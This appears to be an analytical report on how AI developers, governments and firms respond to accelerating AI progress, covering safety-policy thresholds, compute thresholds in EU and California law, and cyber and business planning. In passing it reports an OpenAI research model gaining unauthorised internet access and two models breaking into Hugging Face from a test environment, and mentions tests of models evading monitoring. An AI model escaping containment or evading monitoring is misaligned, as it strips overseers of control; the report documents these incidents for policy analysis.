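Anthropic replies that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while the others continued, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. In its introduction to version 3.4, Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and says the situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

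The critics are right that crossing the threshold now has weaker consequences. In October 2024, Anthropic reaffirmed its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It later dropped the unconditional form of that promise, two weeks after admitting that it found crossing the threshold hard to rule out. No rival had yet forced the choice, so Anthropic never tested the argument about rivals, which may be correct.

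The charge is weaker for the threshold itself. The April and July changes made its definition more precise and kept it close to the 2024 idea. Other changes made the policy stricter. Since April, the trust has had the power to demand outside reviews, and since July, Anthropic has had to say so when it redacts something from a public Risk Report. In November the company chose to announce the crossing early, when it could have said only that none of its current models had crossed the threshold.

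### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other leading developers have also set thresholds for acceleration, but they use different tests. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "high" level when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, measured against a 2024 baseline. It reaches the "critical" level when it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be several months of improvements as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, each made in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024.

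OpenAI's critical level therefore requires progress at five times the old pace, while Anthropic's threshold requires twice the old pace. By the arithmetic in Anthropic's example, a full year at five times the old pace would mean roughly 59,000-fold growth in effective compute. Progress would reach Anthropic's threshold much earlier, but the 2025 OpenAI framework set a harsher consequence, since OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. That framework also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections, so both companies took competition into account.

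The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also separates acceleration from automation. The acceleration level applies when developers have used AI to make progress substantially faster than it was historically. The automation level applies when AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. "Substantially" leaves more to judgment than a multiple of two or five, which makes the test harder for outsiders to enforce, though Anthropic's experience suggests that an exact number doesn't settle a close case either.

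These are 2025 versions, and the companies may have changed them since. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules.

### Pauses after incidents and pauses because of the trend

OpenAI's clearest pause of 2026 was a response to an incident. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It then removed live internet access from frontier training, had its strongest models continually test the containment, and built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also began requiring a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Axios reported an earlier two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which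 OpenAI announced on 18 August.

Anthropic's steps in November had a different cause. Chan and Huamani report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry in September to slow the pace at which it improves its models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, announced measures that Anthropic would take alone, as first steps towards the laws that the essay proposes:

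- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted this, and smaller-scale research continued.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports the aim as making sure that safety and security keep up with the pace of development.
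- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

Version 3.4 required none of these steps, although it lets Anthropic pause whenever it chooses. The steps are also evidence against Mowshowitz's interpretation in October that the company would not slow down alone. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and argues for slowing down only enough to get through the most dangerous period safely.

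The six-week training delay is small compared with the trend. Even if all progress had stopped for those six weeks, the loss would be about a third of a doubling, at one doubling every 131 days. Progress continued, and the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A small effect is plausible if, as Kaplan writes, better algorithms have driven most recent gains, because researchers can keep looking for them while a large training run waits. The six weeks may still be useful for the security and alignment work that Anthropic planned for them.

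The 14-day wait would probably slow progress even less. Suppose a new strongest model arrives every 60 days and makes researchers 12 times as fast, compared with 10 times for the previous model. By Redwood Research's formula, overall progress runs at 2.95 times its normal pace with the newer model and 2.70 times with the older one. Using the older model for 14 days out of every 60 lowers the average to 2.89, a loss of 2%. The main benefit would be two weeks to find problems in a model before it helps build its successor.

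A company that pauses after an incident can resume once it has fixed what went wrong, as OpenAI did after 11 days. A pause in response to steadily faster progress has no such clear endpoint. Anthropic made its pause on releases conditional on better filters, but it set only a minimum length and a month for its training delay, so training could resume in January whether or not the safety work is complete.

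The pause on releases could also make AI progress harder to track from outside. Anthropic can keep using new models internally without releasing them, so public charts such as METR's and Epoch AI's could flatten while the company continues to make progress. Institutions that plan using those charts should check whether the leading companies are still releasing their best models before concluding that progress has slowed.

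## How have governments and their rules kept up?

Anthropic changed the acceleration rules in its safety policy five times in 21 months. Governments can't revise laws that often, and AI models keep improving while a revision is being approved. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both identify the most advanced models mainly by how much computation went into training them. That is only a proxy for capability, and it has become less reliable as algorithms have improved.

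### The EU's threshold

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models available. These providers have to address dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Under Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

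A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the figure suggests. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Its grounds can include benchmark results and the number of users. The threshold therefore mainly determines which providers must notify the Commission without being asked.

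The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a rule it writes under powers granted in an existing law. Article 51 requires it to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.

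The Commission has no deadline for deciding, though. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it checks the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year, but the first full evaluation isn't due until August 2029. If the time horizon of the best models keeps doubling every 131 days, it will have doubled about seven more times by then. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

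If consultation and drafting take six months, a new threshold would take nine months, or twelve if Parliament or the Council asks for more time. The EU's planning suggests that this is realistic. The 2026 amendments to the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, give the Commission about a year, until 2 August 2027, to adopt delegated acts on a different matter, the overlap between the Act and product-safety law.

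### What the EU did change in 2026

The main effect of those amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, was to postpone rules. They concern high-risk AI, such as systems that help decide whom to hire. The Council of the EU gives the original dates, and 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, gives the new ones:

| Rules for | Original date | New date | Doublings during the delay, at 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|
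| Stand-alone high-risk AI | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 3.7 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 2.8 |

The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025. Parliament adopted them on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026), and they were law by the end of July (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*). Eight months is quick for an EU law, but legislators had a hard deadline because the original rules would have applied from 2 August. They have no such deadline for the compute threshold.

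Authorities were given more time partly because they weren't ready. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission their single point of contact for market surveillance. The delay matters less than the doublings suggest, because these rules depend on what people use AI for. Requiring human oversight of hiring decisions makes sense however capable the model is, whereas a compute threshold becomes outdated as models change.

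### California's threshold

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, according to the National Law Review.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to review these definitions every year and recommend any updates, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it (CounselStack reproduces the list). The first two criteria favour a compute threshold, because benchmark scores exist only after training. Outside verification is harder, since Kaplan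 says outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high.

The department can only recommend changes to the definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General make such changes by regulation, but the final law leaves them to the Legislature. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of the Attorney General's power among the amendments, along with the exclusion of models below the compute threshold. California therefore has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a smaller model.

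A bill introduced in early 2027 would normally pass by September and take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the department's report. If the trend changes just after a report, the next report comes a year later and the new definition takes effect a year after that.

| Change | Time needed | Doublings at 207 days | Doublings at 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act on the threshold | 9 to 12 months | 1.3 to 1.8 | 2.1 to 2.8 |
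| EU amending law, as in 2025–26 | 8 months | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| California, counting from a report | 12 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| California, if the trend changes just after a report | 24 months | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| Act of the US Congress | About 3 years | 5.3 | 8.4 |

The last row is a guess based on Amodei's statement in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that Congress can take several years to act. California's slowest case is more worrying for a planner, because 5.6 doublings increase the time horizon 48-fold.

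### Why a compute threshold decays

Suppose a developer needs C₀ operations today to train a model to some level of capability, and algorithms become a times as efficient every year. After t years, reaching the same level takes

C = C₀ / a^t

The threshold stays where it is while the computation needed for a dangerous capability falls below it. Anthropic's example of a normal year has algorithms becoming three times as efficient. The other rows show what happens if algorithms improve at two or three times that pace:

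| Pace of algorithms | Gain per year | Computation needed halves in | It falls tenfold in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| Twice normal | 9-fold | 3.8 months | 13 months |
| Three times normal | 27-fold | 2.5 months | 8 months |

If overall progress ran at twice its normal pace while computation kept growing as before, algorithmic progress would be near the bottom row. The right number would then fall 27-fold in the year California would take to put a new one into law.

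The threshold may decay more slowly than this, because some algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. If small runs gain twofold a year instead of threefold, the tenfold fall takes 40 months instead of 25.

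Kaplan said that most 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Those models are therefore not "frontier models" under SB 53, so the decay has already reached California's threshold. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added that many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which California's definition also counts.

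The immediate legal effect is limited. A company that has trained one model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have passed that mark. If so, Anthropic would still have to publish a safety framework. But developers owe a transparency report only for each new model above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore legally release a record-setting model below it without a transparency report, though it publishes system cards for its models anyway. A company that had never trained a model above the threshold would have no duties as a frontier developer, however capable its models were.

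Nesov also guesses that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the latest algorithms are about three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with 10^26, right at California's limit.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers most of these models. Critics there complained that it covers too many, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (October 2025) predicted the same problem in California. Regulators have a reason to raise a fixed threshold as more computing power and investment push ordinary models over it, but also a reason to lower it as better algorithms give models below it dangerous capabilities. The choice depends on what the threshold is for. Both laws aim at the frontier, which favours raising the threshold as leading developers use more computation. But a model that can help someone build a biological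 weapon is no less dangerous once the frontier has advanced, and a higher threshold could miss even frontier models if companies build them with better algorithms.

No regulator appears to have responded publicly to Kaplan's statement in the two days after it came out on 4 December. California's first review was due four weeks later, giving the department an early chance to address it.

The statement also affects proposals for international agreements. backslashN points to one called Plan A, which would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every computing cluster big enough to use them. If a frontier model needs less computation than Plan A assumed, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner.

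### Would another number work better?

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computation, so a limit based on it goes out of date more slowly than a compute threshold.

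Loss doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining, though. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. At the old pace of 15 points a year, a limit on loss would have missed eight months of progress. Loss can also overstate acceleration. METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as in 2022–2025, while capability measures showed no comparable acceleration.

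Kaplan worries that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own alignment risks. Anthropic proposes combining tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors. This combination is harder to get round than a single number, but it is harder to write into law, and its results come much later than a count of operations would.

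### The voluntary route in the United States

President Trump's administration prefers making agreements with AI companies to regulating them. An order in June 2026 invited developers to give national security agencies up to 30 days' early access to their most cyber-capable models, but gave the government no power to approve or block a release (Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026)). The administration also opposes the patchwork of state laws that includes SB 53, and a December 2025 order aimed to shield AI companies from those laws, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

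The main agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- Controls inside the company that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use.
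- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met Trump's AI task force. They agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December (Faisal (2026), *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). A roadmap for technical controls on cyber and biological risks is due the same day, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027 (中财网 (2026), *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师*). The companies also set a January date for board reviews (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

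The last of these dates falls 124 days after signature, slightly less than one doubling at the 131-day pace. No law in the table above could move that fast. The tradeoff is that companies face no penalty for missing a date. The four layers also don't depend on how quickly capabilities grow. An auditor may find in January that a control works, but the accord doesn't require another check if the company's models improve unusually fast in spring.

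The accord looks unlikely to become law under this president. Mascellino reports that the text allows for eventual legislation, but that Trump called it morally binding and told the companies to police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also stressed working with the companies instead of regulating them. In November, Bloomberg reported Trump telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he also accepted that AI's "bad elements" need careful management.

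### Amodei's five principles for a law

Amodei argued on 30 November that voluntary steps are not enough, and Amodei sets out five principles for US legislation:

- Developers assess the risks of the models they sell, which SB 53 already covers in part.
- Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with no real human control.
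- Developers pace the frontier, slowing development so that safety work can keep up.

Amodei wants a federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to stay liable for harm even if they comply with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but disputes the premise that careful companies can make the risks very small, which in Mowshowitz's view Amodei asserts without much argument. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic, by racing to lead so that other companies copy its safety practices, draws them into the race, and that those practices are far from adequate.

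Enforcing a speed limit also requires a way to measure speed. METR's interval for Anthropic is 1.3 to 3 times, and with one that wide, a regulator enforcing a limit of two times could neither prove a breach nor clear the company.

Limits on what goes into research are easier to check than limits on progress. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work and disclose how much of it goes to improving capabilities. In their example, that share falls from 66% without pacing to 20% with it. They concede that the basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, for instance by mislabelling research as customer service. With stronger auditing, they think the error could fall to about 6%, small enough to detect a cut of that size. But cutting the share by about two-thirds would slow progress by less than that if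 researchers find better algorithms with the remaining computing power.

Kapoor and Narayanan object that drastic measures concentrate power in a few companies, but this applies mainly to the last two principles. They have already accepted transparency and auditing in a joint statement with the AI Futures Project. A bill limited to the first three principles would therefore have the broadest support, and it would produce the measurements that a speed limit needs.

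The politics may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal AI bills have largely stalled under the Republicans and that Democratic leaders want to pass one, though the White House may resist. Overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of each house.

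### Can governments see an acceleration themselves?

The EU has the strongest legal powers to inspect AI models. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is where an acceleration would appear first.

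Legal powers also don't guarantee that regulators learn of incidents early. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

The UK AI Security Institute has the most public experience of measuring trends. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, and that December it published a *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of over 30 models and estimates how fast their cyber skills were improving. Its US counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's best-known reports assess individual models, such as those of China's DeepSeek, and there is little public information about the size of its staff.

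Both bodies depend on developers voluntarily giving them access to models. The newsletter Superintelligence reports that the US centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, and that Microsoft signed a broader agreement with the UK institute. Such tests can add a data point to a capability trend some weeks before the public sees the model, but they don't show how long the model took to build or how much AI helped to build it.

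The gap between released and internal models further limits government testing. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 notes that the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A government that tests models only when companies are about to release them would still be measuring the previous generation.

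Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders can't currently see inside AI companies. It publishes figures on its own research partly to give governments a better view, but it chooses what to publish. An official would need the kind of access METR had to check the figures.

If government evaluators had such access, redactions would matter less to them than to METR, because a regulator can act on confidential evidence without publishing it, as financial supervisors do with banks. The regulator would still need people who can interpret that evidence.

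## What should firms that use AI change, and what should they leave alone?

A firm that uses AI can measure the effect on its own costs, output and staff time. Those measurements are the best guide for most of its plans, since faster capability growth has so far had little visible effect on business results. Security is the main exception, because attackers can use better models whether or not the firm does.

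### What firms report so far

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported by Fortune in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60%. The share is also much higher in surveys that include many large companies. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June on behalf of the consultancy McKinsey. More than a third were at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. Nearly nine in ten of all respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business.

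Reported profits from AI have not kept up with its use. In the survey, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to operating profit, about the same as in 2025. The share who credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its effect significant was also unchanged, at about 6%. Over the same year, a 131-day doubling time would have made the time horizon of the best models about seven times longer. Gains could have grown at firms that already had some without changing the 37% figure, but then the 6% should have risen too.

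In the same survey, 80% of individual workers said AI had made them more productive. Nearly three-quarters of the most successful 6% of firms had fundamentally redesigned how work passes through the organisation, compared with a quarter of the rest. This doesn't prove that redesign causes profit, since profitable firms can better afford to redesign. But redesign takes time, and a better model shortens that time much less than it shortens a coding task.

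### METR's productivity experiments

METR's trial of early 2025, in which developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, is now mainly of historical interest. It covered only 16 people, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Even then, METR (2025) worried that people would conclude from the result that AI tools were not useful in general, even though models completed tasks of one to two hours in its own tests.

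METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that benefit most. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they feared having to do them without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on any one task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models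 probably do speed developers up but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

The 2025 slowdown is therefore not a good reason for a firm to hold back AI tools, but no METR trial gives an expected gain that a firm can budget for either. A firm can run its own comparison. In its May survey of 349 technical workers, METR checked the seven who claimed the largest gains, at least tenfold on two measures. It could see public output from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value of their work. METR's advice to AI companies also suits other firms. It recommends asking managers as well as the people who use the tools, and asking how much more valuable the work has become instead of how much faster it goes.

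### Why success on tasks can outrun usefulness

Answers to METR's survey suggested that faster work isn't always more valuable. Work can also pass a test without being usable. METR reported in March 2026 that the people who run software projects would reject many of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench, a standard programming test.

The other work around a task limits the gain as well. Kwa gives a formula for this, which a firm can apply to its software teams:

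U = [ β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β) ]^(1/(σ−1))

U is how many times as much work the team gets done with AI, β is the share of its time that went on coding before AI, and g is how many times as fast it now codes. σ measures how easily extra code can make up for less of everything else, such as review and deciding what to build. At σ = 0 it can't, because every feature needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of everything else. At σ = 1 the formula becomes U = g^β.

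Dubach (2026) puts coding at 25% to 35% of the work of making software. With β at 30%, total output rises by these factors:

| Coding speed | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| 10 times | 1.37 | 1.58 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 1.42 | 1.88 | 4.0 |

If σ is zero, raising the coding speedup from 10 times to 100 times adds only about 4% to output. A manager can get a rough idea of σ by looking at where work piles up. If finished code already waits a week for review, a better coding model will mostly lengthen the queue.

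### Security plans should change first

Attackers face fewer of these obstacles. They can try many times, they usually know at once whether an attack worked, and they don't have to reorganise a company to benefit. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

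The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this trend with time horizons, the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons doubled every eight months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a one-time jump.

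The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months is based on a suite with only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a horizon. Still, leaving out any single model changes the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. A firm that reassesses its cyber risk once a year should expect attackers' horizons to grow 2.8-fold between reviews if they double every eight months, and 5.9-fold if they double every 4.7 months.

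On 1 December AISI published results from its hardest simulated company network, which it built without a deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, with cyber safeguards switched off. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra as $168. No security staff were watching the network, it was smaller than most company networks, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do against a static target, but it tells us much less about how they would do against a firm whose staff respond to alarms.

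Safeguards on commercial models give firms limited time to prepare. AISI found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months for models from 2025. The NCSC expects open models to reach similar abilities during 2027.

Clubic reported that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI and says attackers still exploit about 1.4% of the flaws. That works out to roughly 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. Yet *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that UK officials had seen no matching rise in exploitation as of early November. Attackers may be using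 more flaws without attacking more often, or the rise may still be coming.

### What a 30-day patching rule assumes

Many firms set a deadline for installing a security update, or patch. If attackers can use a flaw A days after its disclosure and the firm patches it P days after disclosure, the firm is exposed for P − A days. The table shows this exposure for a firm that patches on the day of its deadline.

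| Attackers can use the flaw after | 30-day rule | 14-day rule | 1-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 10 days | none | none |
| 5 days | 25 days | 9 days | none |
| 1 day | 29 days | 13 days | none |
| 6 hours | almost 30 days | almost 14 days | 18 hours |

A rule to patch within 30 days fully protects a firm only if attackers take at least that long to exploit a flaw. Many attackers were faster than that before the 2026 models appeared. According to VulnCheck figures in BISS Ltd's *14 Days Is No Longer Enough*, nearly 30% of the flaws exploited in early 2025 were attacked within 24 hours of disclosure. If attackers speed up from five days to six hours, a firm that patches on day 30 is exposed for just under 30 days instead of 25. A firm that patches on day 14 is exposed for almost 14 days instead of nine, an increase of about half. For slow patchers, the new danger comes more from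 the number of flaws and the low cost of attacks, which make smaller firms worth attacking.

The rule also assumes that a patch exists. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) points out that there may not be one yet, and that testing a patch takes time. The law firm recommends rehearsing emergency changes and using temporary protections, such as dividing the network into separate parts and monitoring it more closely.

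Official deadlines have become much shorter, but only for some systems. The UK's Cyber Essentials certification requires patching within 14 days. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off lower-risk ones. The deadline is three days for some flaws that attackers already exploit and can exploit automatically. In May the UK's NCSC recommended automatic updates wherever possible, with exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. The NCSC went further in December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC asks organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)" and considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably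 out of date.

Firms should follow this advice now, because taking an unneeded system off the internet costs little and they would rarely regret it even if the trend slowed. A rule to patch everything within hours would be an over-reaction. If 1.4% of flaws are exploited, about 99 of every 100 emergency fixes would close a flaw that nobody exploits, and a hurried update can itself break a working system. Firms should patch systems that face the internet within hours and most others on the normal schedule. They also need to plan for break-ins they fail to prevent, as New Zealand's NCSC advises. Switching to quantum-resistant encryption takes years and needs a separate plan.

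### Software contracts

AI coding tools have already changed what firms buy. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own. This makes long software contracts riskier, and a firm can calculate how much risk they add.

Suppose a supplier charges 100 a year on a yearly contract and 80 a year on a three-year one. A firm that stays for three years saves 60 with the long contract. If it leaves after one year, it must still pay 240, while a yearly contract would have cost 100, so it loses 140. The long contract is cheaper on average only if the chance of leaving after one year is below 30%. If the firm can end the contract after a year for a fee of 40, leaving early loses it only 20, and the long contract is cheaper on average as long as that chance is below 75%.

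Faster AI progress raises the chance that a firm will drop a software product, but much more for some products than for others. A firm may soon replace a simple reporting tool with something its own staff build in a week. It is less likely to replace its accounting system, where most of the value is in the records and in meeting legal requirements. When renewing contracts for simple tools, a firm should ask for a shorter term or the right to leave early for a fee. Breaking existing contracts to build everything in-house would go too far, because the firm would then have to maintain and patch that software itself.

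Contracts for AI services also need to protect firms against price rises. About a fifth of respondents told Tinkoff and colleagues that running costs had limited their use of AI. Todd notes that the price of renting computing power used to fall by around 30% a year but rose sharply in early 2026. A price cap and the right to switch models are therefore more useful than a promise to buy a fixed volume.

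### Hiring and training

Firms have expected more job cuts from AI than they have made. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Now 39% expect cuts. If the ratio of actual to expected cuts stays the same, about 17% will make them.

Studies disagree about AI's effect on young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure. One would expect the French pattern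 if firms respond to AI by recruiting less before they dismiss anyone.

A firm loses little by waiting for evidence before it cuts hiring. If 10% of its staff leave each year, it can shrink by 10% in a year by not replacing them, without dismissing anyone. It should cut a hiring plan when its own records show that a job needs fewer hours and the quality has held up for several months. Freezing entry-level hiring because of a published doubling time is an over-reaction that takes years to repair. A firm that skips two yearly intakes of 20 people could be short of up to 40 experienced staff five years later, and it may need them to check what AI produces.

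Firms should revise their training budgets earlier. Lessons on one tool go out of date with the tool, so a firm should buy them for a few months at a time. The skill of checking AI's work stays useful longer, and the need for it is growing. In the McKinsey survey, 47% of middle managers and other staff below executive level reported at least one strain from AI, such as mental fatigue or too much output to deal with.

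### Data-centre leases

The companies that supply computing power have made the largest bets on continued growth. In spring, The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026) put the 2026 capital spending of the five largest at more than $650 billion and argued that commitments of this size make sense only if corporate customers eventually become more productive. In late October, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, including leases of up to 30 years.

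No capability trend can justify a 30-year lease. If the time horizon kept doubling every 131 days, it would double more than 80 times before the lease ended, which is absurd. The trend also doesn't settle whether demand for computing power will rise, because better algorithms reduce the computation a given task needs, while cheaper and more capable AI attracts more use. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025.

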